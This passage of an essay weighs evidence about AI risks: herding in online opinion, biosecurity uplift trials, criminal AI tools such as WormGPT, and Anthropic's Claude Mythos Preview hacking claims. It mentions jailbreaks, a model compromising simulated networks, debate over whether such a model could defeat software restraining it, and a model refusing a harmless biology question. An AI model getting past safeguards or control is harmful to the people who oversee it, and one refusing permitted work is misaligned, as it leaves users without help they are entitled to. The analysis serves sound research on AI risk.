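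*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis of 51 studies of an operation that removes tumours after bowel cancer has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations. Outright false citations are less common but not rare. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the statement they were cited for at all. Researchers have also audited the citations behind claims about AI and bioterrorism.

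### Separating what people saw from what they heard

Members of LessWrong and related forums have proposed habits that would keep herds from forming. Most are ways of publishing the private evidence that stays hidden in the herding model.

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argue for exchanging evidence instead of conclusions in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. In their example, Jane and James both start with a 20% belief that a coin is biased toward heads. After five flips each, Jane is 65% sure that it is biased and James is 39% sure. Averaging their beliefs gives 52%, but the right answer is 83%. Jane's flips were about 7.5 times as likely with a biased coin and James's about 2.5 times, so together they multiply the odds of bias by 19. Averaging goes wrong because it counts their shared starting doubt twice. Salamon and Rayhawk also warn that if Jane and James had watched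 the same five flips, multiplying would make them far too confident.

Few people posting about a new model will work out a likelihood ratio. *What epistemic hygiene norms should there be?* (Sotala, 2012) includes an easier habit in its list of norms. People who agree with a claim should say whether they have their own evidence or were persuaded by what others presented. If others persuaded them, they should tell readers not to count their agreement as further evidence. The list also includes a stricter rule, to pass on only what one has verified, but Sotala points out that nobody can verify more than a tiny fraction of what they believe. A commenter suggests a sensible compromise, passing on the idea and naming the person it came from.

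Users of the EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, call a view formed without deferring to others an "independent impression". EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for what people thought before they took other opinions into account. Someone can use the term to write "my independent impression is that model M is no better than the last one, but people I trust disagree, so I think it probably is better". Readers then get both the evidence and the overall judgement. The term also makes it easier to dissent alone without claiming to know better than everyone else.

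In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) complained that people readily say when they expect advanced AI but seldom say how they arrived at the date. He suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent, when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. The number was a guess, but the worry is reasonable, and it also applies to opinions about a model that few people have used.

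### Tracing reports to their origin

Even when others don't follow these norms, a reader can often trace each report back to whoever first ran the model or saw the document, and then count those original observations instead of the posts.

Suppose twelve posts say that M wrote a working exploit. Seven link to the same thread, three quote a newsletter that summarises that thread, one comes from a user who ran M herself on a different program, and one says only "hearing this from several people". The twelve posts contain two original observations, the one in the thread and the user's own, plus one report that can't be traced to a source. If each observation multiplies the odds by 5 and the untraceable report leaves them unchanged, a claim that started at 1% reaches about 20%. Treating all twelve posts as independent observations would have made it a near certainty. Whether 20% is enough to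 act on depends on the consequences of being wrong.

The two observations also need checking for anything they share, such as a prompt, a test program or a friend who helped both people. Several tests by one company also share that company's methods and interests. It is especially important to check whether the second tester had read about the earlier observation, because people who expect a success may grade a doubtful result generously.

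Sometimes a repeated claim can't be traced to its source. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"* discusses an attempt to find the origin of published claims about how many doctors die by suicide. The researchers could not identify a single primary source. Every chain of citations ended in a paper that gave no further citation, made no such claim or could not be opened. Such a claim may still be true, but the number of papers repeating it is no reason to believe it.

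Anonymous sources make it hard to tell whether two reports are independent. Neither *The New York Times* nor Axios named its sources for the requested pause in cryptography research, so outsiders can't tell whether the reporters spoke to different officials or to the same one. The second report still adds some evidence, because each newsroom has editors who should check the story, but it adds less than a fully independent report would.

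## Claims about biological weapons

Policy papers were warning that chatbots could help people make biological weapons before anyone had published much evidence of it. In 2023 a LessWrong user called 1a3orn checked the citations behind one such warning, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper was about open models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. GovAI concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first, and gave biological weapons as one reason.

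### Following the citations

1a3orn looked for evidence that a model supplies information people couldn't easily get from textbooks, videos or a web search. 1a3orn also looked for evidence that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons, since the obstacle might instead be materials, equipment or skill.

The research that GovAI cited on this question mostly led back to one experiment, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got relevant answers. No group looked for the same information with only a search engine, and the paper didn't discuss how well such a group would have done. The experiment showed that chatbots would pass on such information, but not that they provided more than people could already find on the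 internet. Other policy documents cited it too, so one uncontrolled experiment came to look like a body of evidence, much as in Greenberg's muscle-disease case. A follow-up study from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, also had no group that used only a search engine.

1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company said that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than they could with internet access alone. That was the right comparison, but Anthropic published only its conclusion.

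Several people with a stake in the research conceded points in the comments. A co-author of the follow-up study acknowledged that some of the criticism was justified. A SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current models raised the risk, and hoped someone would repeat the follow-up study with a control group. A co-author of the GovAI paper accepted the criticism of the literature the paper cited.

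They pointed out that GovAI's paper was about future models, and that a footnote explicitly said it did not claim existing ones were already too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but answered that the paper called for policies soon and supported them with experiments on current models. The SecureBio employee added that researchers may have evidence that is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn accepted that this can happen, but thought that people who ask for laws based on secret evidence should be especially careful with the evidence they do show.

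The audit also overstated what GovAI's paper recommended, describing it as an argument for banning powerful open models. Commenters pointed out that the paper did not recommend banning current ones. SecureBio's follow-up had proposed liability and compulsory insurance.

1a3orn was right about the citations. But a lack of good evidence that models help is not evidence that they don't. One commenter warned opponents of regulation not to base their argument on the weakness of 2023 models. The argument about future models was a reason to run controlled tests and repeat them as models improved.

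### A trial at the laboratory bench

In the first controlled tests, people wrote plans. OpenAI ran one in 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students, according to a survey of uplift studies posted on the EA Forum in mid-2026. Those who could use GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. A written plan is also weak evidence of whether its author could carry it out.

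*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked with low-risk materials on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and also the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

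The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

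The trial was imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as an increase from 6.6% without AI to about 12% with it.

The smaller steps produced more data. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so the comparisons are far from independent. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95%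 interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that AI helped at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so its result is only suggestive.

### Large gains on a computer

A result published the same month seemed to contradict the trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks. Some novices could use several models from about the same period as those in the trial, and the others had only the internet. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI. Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

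Both results can be true, because answering a question about laboratory work is only part of doing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of making a correct plan from 20% to 60%, and that 15% of people with a correct plan can carry it out. AI then triples the overall success rate, from 3% to 9%. In two groups of 77 people, that means about two successes without AI and seven with it, a difference a trial could easily miss. Participants in Active Site's trial seem to have noticed the difference between having a plan and carrying it out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

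A lack of practical skill is only part of the explanation, however. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials and 12 of them finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, which suggested that most of the failures happened in the lab work. The new analysis found that many had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones, and that 31 of the 48 who failed had started their last attempt with a plan that couldn't work.

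Earlier models often gave wrong advice at this step, but Rodriguez and colleagues write that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Better advice would not have helped everyone with a bad plan, since some might have failed in the lab anyway, but this part of the barrier can shrink as models improve. In SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that security should not depend on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

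The novices in both studies probably failed to get the most out of the models. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the trial's results were known, how many participants would complete the three core tasks. The 77 included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

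| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, largely because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. In Hong and colleagues' pooled model, success on the three core tasks was 1.32 times as high with AI. This is very close to what the virologists implied, but the estimate is far too uncertain to show which group better predicted AI's effect. Experts who find a skill easy may forget how hard it was to learn, which would lead them to overstate the danger from novices with or without AI.

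Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered a second time after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable response to a trial that made a very large effect look unlikely without ruling out a moderate one. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

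### How the two studies were retold

The shortest retelling of the laboratory trial is "AI does not help". Hong and colleagues' summary is more careful. They reported that models did not substantially increase the number of novices who finished, but were associated with a modest benefit. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that AI "didn't significantly help". It kept the date of the models and the fact that the participants were novices, but left out the gains on intermediate steps and the width of the interval. Many readers will also take "significantly" to mean "much", when it refers to a statistical test. The title of Rodriguez and colleagues' article, "Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?", presents the absence of uplift as a fact, although they argue in the article that the trial understates what newer models could do. The EA Forum survey states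 that no group completed all the core tasks, when nine people did.

| What "AI does not help" leaves out | What the trial involved |
|---|---|
| Which models | Those of mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks |
| Which people | Novices, so the result says little about trained biologists |
| How certain | Anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling |
| Partial progress | The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps |
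| The conditions | A laboratory and materials provided, safety filters off, and no end-to-end project |

The first four omissions make AI look less useful than the evidence allows. The last can make it look more useful, because a novice acting alone would have to find a laboratory and materials and get past the filters. The trial tested separate skills, so even a large gain would not have shown that novices could make a weapon.

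Claims about the computer study were distorted in the other direction, starting with its own abstract. The abstract says that novices with AI were "4.16 × more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Going from 5% to a little over 17% makes people about three and a half times as accurate, and they are still wrong more than four times in five. The abstract also says that most participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which could mean that they never mentioned the subject.

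The one-page version of Zhang and colleagues' study on their publisher's website opens by saying that novices outperformed "even experts", and only later mentions that this happened on three of four benchmarks. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, criticizes press coverage for leading with the 4.16 figure, which it says stops sounding impressive once people see the underlying scores of 5% and 17%. That is fair, but tripling a low score on questions this hard is still a substantial gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, does much better than most. It describes both studies together, gives the date of the models in the laboratory trial, and suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. But it too repeats the 4.16 figure as a gain in accuracy.

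Headlines can also merge different dangers. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", 2026) mentions 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A drug-discovery AI had designed the molecules on a computer, and someone would still have to make them. Toxic molecules are also chemical hazards rather than germs. According to the article's introduction, quite a few scientists consider existing protections adequate, a view the headline omits.

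### Trials with newer models

No finished laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to be public, partly because such trials are slow and expensive. A co-author of the Active Site trial writes in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that developers released four new leading models while it was running. The co-author proposes repeating such trials about every six months. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a "snapshot" and says the organisation is committed to repeating the study.

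The newer evidence comes mostly from planning exercises that developers run themselves. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection writes that because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, it could only conclude that neither model gives novices material help. That doesn't follow, since a small and noisy sample leaves the question open. The comparison is more useful for judging how much risk releasing Beam would add. If Beam is no more helpful than a model anyone can already download, releasing it adds little risk, however helpful both are. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

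People with training may be a greater concern than novices. According to the EA Forum survey, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with 33 participants, described as doctoral-level biologists. Their plans averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference, though judges considered none of the plans fully workable. The survey found no laboratory trial with people above novice level. Unlike the 2023 paper that 1a3orn audited, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* claims that AI agents can now do some biological design work by themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before.

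Opinions differ on whether to watch experts or novices. Experts can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they should benefit from a better model first, and a trial with novices would then give a late warning. But novices vastly outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, the United States would have about 300 such people but probably none among its 200,000 or so biologists with doctorates. This calculation, however, assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want this, and the 2001 anthrax letters probably came from a senior biodefence researcher.

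### Evidence that only developers hold

1a3orn's 2023 complaint about Anthropic's secrecy still applies to much of the evidence, although system cards now give far more detail. Some of the secrecy makes the tests better. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test of predicting the outcomes of biology experiments. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model could not have read the answers, but outsiders can't check them either. Governments also hold some of the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

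Outsiders can see when a developer strengthens its safeguards. This usually means only that the developer's tests can't rule out that the model could seriously help an attacker, as with the extra safeguards of 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with strong protections, it said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, according to Transformer.

A likelihood ratio shows how much a developer's decision to add safeguards should change someone's estimate that its model is dangerous. Suppose a careful developer would add them 90% of the time if its model gave attackers meaningful help, and 45% of the time if it didn't, out of caution or to protect its reputation. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that to 33% if the developer adds safeguards. If the developer decides against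 them, the estimate should fall to about 4%. The decision not to add safeguards is the stronger evidence with these invented numbers, but it would be very weak evidence if the developer were careless.

The trial's co-author advises companies to build safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need, because safeguards take months to develop and using them early helps reduce wrongful refusals. This is good advice, but as more developers follow it, people can infer less about a model's capabilities from a new safeguard.

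A refusal is weak evidence of what a model can do. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a routine question about preparing clinical samples, which Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A notice told users that the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. The older Opus 5 answered the same question, as did four open models, and an expert colleague rated two of the open models' answers above Opus 5's. The question was harmless, so the refusal was mainly evidence about the filter, but someone who saw only the refusal could have concluded that Opus 5.5 had dangerous knowledge the other models lacked, or that it was bad at biology.

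## Claims about hacking

Criminals openly advertise AI tools for hacking and fraud, so outsiders can read both the sales pitches and the buyers' complaints. AI developers also make claims about hacking, and the most disputed in 2026 concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two kinds of claim need different checks, because a criminal seller may be offering a model that doesn't exist, while Anthropic was describing a real model that few outsiders could try.

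### WormGPT and FraudGPT

WormGPT went on sale on several criminal forums in June 2023 as a private chatbot without safeguards. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, by the security company Sophos, describes a slick launch with posters and sample answers. A rival product, FraudGPT, supposedly wrote malware that antivirus programs couldn't detect. Both products got heavy news coverage, and commentators warned of "mutating malware" and a "frenzy" on the forums. Sophos looked at four forums and found no such frenzy. Two of them had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period.

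WormGPT closed in August 2023. Its developer blamed media attention and wrote that the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The developer said anyone could do as well with a widely known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Users on two forums called WormGPT a scam, and others said the same of FraudGPT.

Angry customers aren't proof of fraud, and a developer who wants journalists to go away has a reason to belittle the product, but other evidence points the same way. Sophos found eight similar products. One of them, XXXGPT, cost $90 a month and promised no censorship, yet a user who tried the demo found that it still refused requests. Another, WolfGPT, appeared from its code to be a wrapper, a thin layer of software that passes requests to someone else's model. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites 2023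 research by Zilong Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 such services and found only eight underlying ones. Lin's team did get phishing emails and basic malicious code out of the services, but the claim that criminals had built a new and more dangerous kind of model was exaggerated.

### What criminals say about AI

Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether AI was changing everyday cybercrime. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that started between 1 November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. One matching post was enough to include a thread, and the search terms included "model", so many of the threads probably had little to do with AI.

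The researchers then had a language model sort the threads by what posters said about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. The model labelled 97.3% of the threads "other", a category that would include a thread about running a romance scam with AI. Someone could easily misreport this as "97% of criminals' talk about AI has nothing to do with crime", but the study gives no overall share for AI use in crime. The model labelled 2,603 threads as related to vibe coding, and the researchers read them and found roughly 80% relevant. The relevant threads made up about 2% of the sample, not counting any the model missed, and many were about day jobs and hobby projects.

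The main findings therefore come from manual reading. Two researchers labelled those 2,603 threads and 600 others drawn at random, half of which were spread across topics, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. They warn that the threads the language model chose would have been "wholly misleading" on their own, because those threads made coding look far more common than it was.

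Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw, and no significant evidence that products like WormGPT had taught beginners to write working tools. Threads about these products were mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code with AI. The researchers explain the small effect by noting that most low-level cybercrime runs on ready-made scripts, so writing code was never the main obstacle.

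Criminals did adopt AI for schemes that already relied on high volume. They used it to fill spam websites that earn advertising money, to run social media bots and to chat with the victims of romance scams. In 2023 one seller offered fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each. Most of the money-making schemes still took a lot of manual work and earned little. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of to them.

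The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, many forum members had started using Claude, mostly for ordinary programming, as the legitimate software industry had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and scammers were selling fake access. Hughes and colleagues again found no evidence that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of the business.

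They recognise that open forums show little of closed groups or the most capable attackers, but argue that if AI had made a big difference, somebody would be selling the tools or writing the guides. This argument is convincing for the beginners' market, where sellers need customers and success brings status. It is much weaker for skilled attackers, who have good reasons to keep a working method to themselves.

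Two other studies broadly agree. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes one co-written by the criminologist Benoît Dupont, which covered 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025. Most experimenting involved mainstream products, and ChatGPT appeared in just over half of the threads that mentioned a legal product. Fifty threads discussed criminal products, many of which were wrappers. WormGPT accounted for 26% of product mentions about two years after the original closed, so mentions of the name are weak evidence of how many people had a working product. Dupont expects scams to benefit from AI sooner than malware. He has suggested tracking adverts as a warning sign, but adds that "advertising does not mean adoption".

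*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a darknet forum modelled on Reddit. It divided fraud into six stages, from learning techniques and acquiring stolen data to forging documents and laundering money. AI had spread quickly through the communities where people share knowledge, but those concerned with the later, practical stages remained "largely untouched". This may partly reflect what each community is for, since people who meet to discuss methods will discuss a new one. A money launderer could also use a chatbot every day without mentioning it.

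All of these studies miss recent models, which matters for any claim that criminals "can't" do something with AI.

| Study | Data end | Some of the models it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dupont's, as reported by Help Net Security | 31 July 2025 | GPT-5 and everything since |
| Hughes and colleagues, main sample | 10 December 2025 | All 2026 models |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | January 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and everything since |
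| Hughes and colleagues, extended sample | 10 July 2026 | GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 |

The extended sample overlaps with the release of Mythos Preview, but only selected organisations had access to it, so forum members had nothing to report about using it.

### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme that gave defenders early access to the model. Its main claims were that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser; that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws; that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would misuse them; and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

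Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access at the launch, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Restricting a model on safety grounds is also good advertising, so the restriction alone couldn't prove that the danger was real. The software developer Simon Willison nevertheless found the reasoning persuasive, and said so on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

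The claim quickly became more extreme in newspapers. Thomas Friedman wrote in *The New York Times* that "superintelligent" AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". He said that if the model became widely available, every criminal, terrorist group and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure system, which Anthropic had not claimed. A flaw in an operating system may let an attacker crash a machine or gain extra rights on it, but many flaws can't be used to take control, and a power station usually has other protections.

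Some commentators extended the argument to whether AI itself can be controlled. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the EA Forum, criticises the podcaster Rob Wiblin for suggesting that a model this good at finding flaws could defeat the software meant to restrain it. The post argues that better tools for finding flaws should also help people restrain new models. That depends on whether people fix the flaws before a model can use them, and fixing them turned out to be slow.

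### The sceptics' case

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Friedman's column and disputes it, arguing that the abilities were not new. In 2024 GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws in one test, and Anthropic had already credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown ones. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a public benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a gain he calls solid incremental progress.

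He is right that AI had been finding flaws for some time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best scores on one benchmark rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But the gain between the two models was larger than it sounds, because the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The comparison also leaves out exploit writing, at which Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox test.

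Newport's other main argument was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. He cited a report from the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then listed an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort as a further finding. A commenter pointed out that both came from the same experiment, by a company called Aisle. Tracing reports to their origin can prevent this kind of double counting.

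Aisle also gave the small models an easier task. It showed them the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects. Aisle acknowledges that its results are an upper limit on what the small models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that good software around a model can narrow down the code in much the same way. That is plausible, but according to the commenter, Aisle didn't demonstrate it. Narrowing down the code is important because o3 found the flaw in Heelan's test much less often when it had more code to read.

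Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. This is too strong if it means treating the claims as false. Anthropic's reputation would suffer if its partners tried the model and found nothing, so the announcement was some evidence for its claims, but weak evidence for the size of the advance, which outsiders couldn't measure.

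In September, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI companies, included the Mythos claims in a longer list of hype. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), the Japanese edition of an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, they argue that terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue model" make products look powerful and shift responsibility away from the companies that build them. They also discuss incidents in which AI companies' own models had hacked other organisations, and attribute these mainly to poor security. Their point about responsibility holds however capable the models are. Many organisations have poor security, though, so that explanation is less reassuring than it sounds.

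### An independent test and three versions of it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own test within about a week of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. In a harder test, models had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

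This makes it hard to defend Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

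Journalists reported AISI's post in quite different ways. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, though the word does not appear in the post. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, led with what AISI could not determine and wrote that the question was still open. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, included the main condition, that the networks were weakly defended.

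*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) presents the result as support for Anthropic's claims about finding flaws. It also repeats the observation that the model got further the more computing AISI paid for. The test supports the general claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. It can't confirm that the model found thousands of flaws in real software, because AISI tested it on practice systems.

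The April result was soon out of date. Mythos Preview had failed AISI's other simulation, which involved industrial control systems. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had solved it in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten. The rise from three to six on the company network could easily be chance with so few attempts, but no version had solved the industrial simulation before. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so whether "Mythos failed the industrial test" was true depended on which version was meant.

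### Many more flaws, few recorded fixes

Anthropic claimed its model had found thousands of flaws, but in the first public count, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could find perhaps 40 in public records in April, or perhaps none. A comment on the political blog Moon of Alabama (2026) passed on a story from The Register that called the model a "nothingburger". The count supported a fair complaint about how little outsiders could check, but it was almost no evidence about the model. Finders usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while somebody fixes it, so there would have been few public records in April whether the claim was true or false.

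Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published in May, provided better evidence. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 apparent flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic's partners had reportedly found more than 10,000 others in their own software, though outsiders couldn't check most of those.

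The number of recorded flaws also rose sharply across the industry. In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the technology site Clubic reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. At that share, an increase from 50,000 to 100,000 recorded flaws would raise the number exploited from 700 to 1,400, though sceptics could cite the steady percentage as a sign that little had changed. The share for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

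Glasswing's visible part in this increase is small. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. Anthropic's programme was meant to fix flaws before attackers found them, so a low number of exploited flaws is the result it would hope for and can't show that the flaws were harmless.

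VulnCheck's main criticism was that few findings were marked as fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings in September. By early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, nearly 12,000 more than in September, but only 217 fixes.

Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings makes the failure look worse than it was, because most of the findings had never reached the people who could fix them. In October, Anthropic wrote that it had found over 29,000 "candidate" flaws and that people had reviewed only about 6,000. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a more useful number, 4,866 further flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the flaws reported or fixed were fixed, which is still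 very low but higher than the 0.6% for all findings.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly right and partly based on a misreading. He points out that the record covers only open-source projects to which Anthropic reports flaws, so it omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox alone outnumber the 217 in the record, so 217 can't be the total for Glasswing.

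VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's accuracy figure, which had risen to 94.2% by November, because the record lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. But a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else found first, so it counts against the model's originality rather than its accuracy. A more troubling result for Anthropic comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. Maintainers may apply a stricter standard than Anthropic's reviewers, and one project is a small sample, but accuracy above 90% in one set of findings doesn't guarantee the same accuracy elsewhere.

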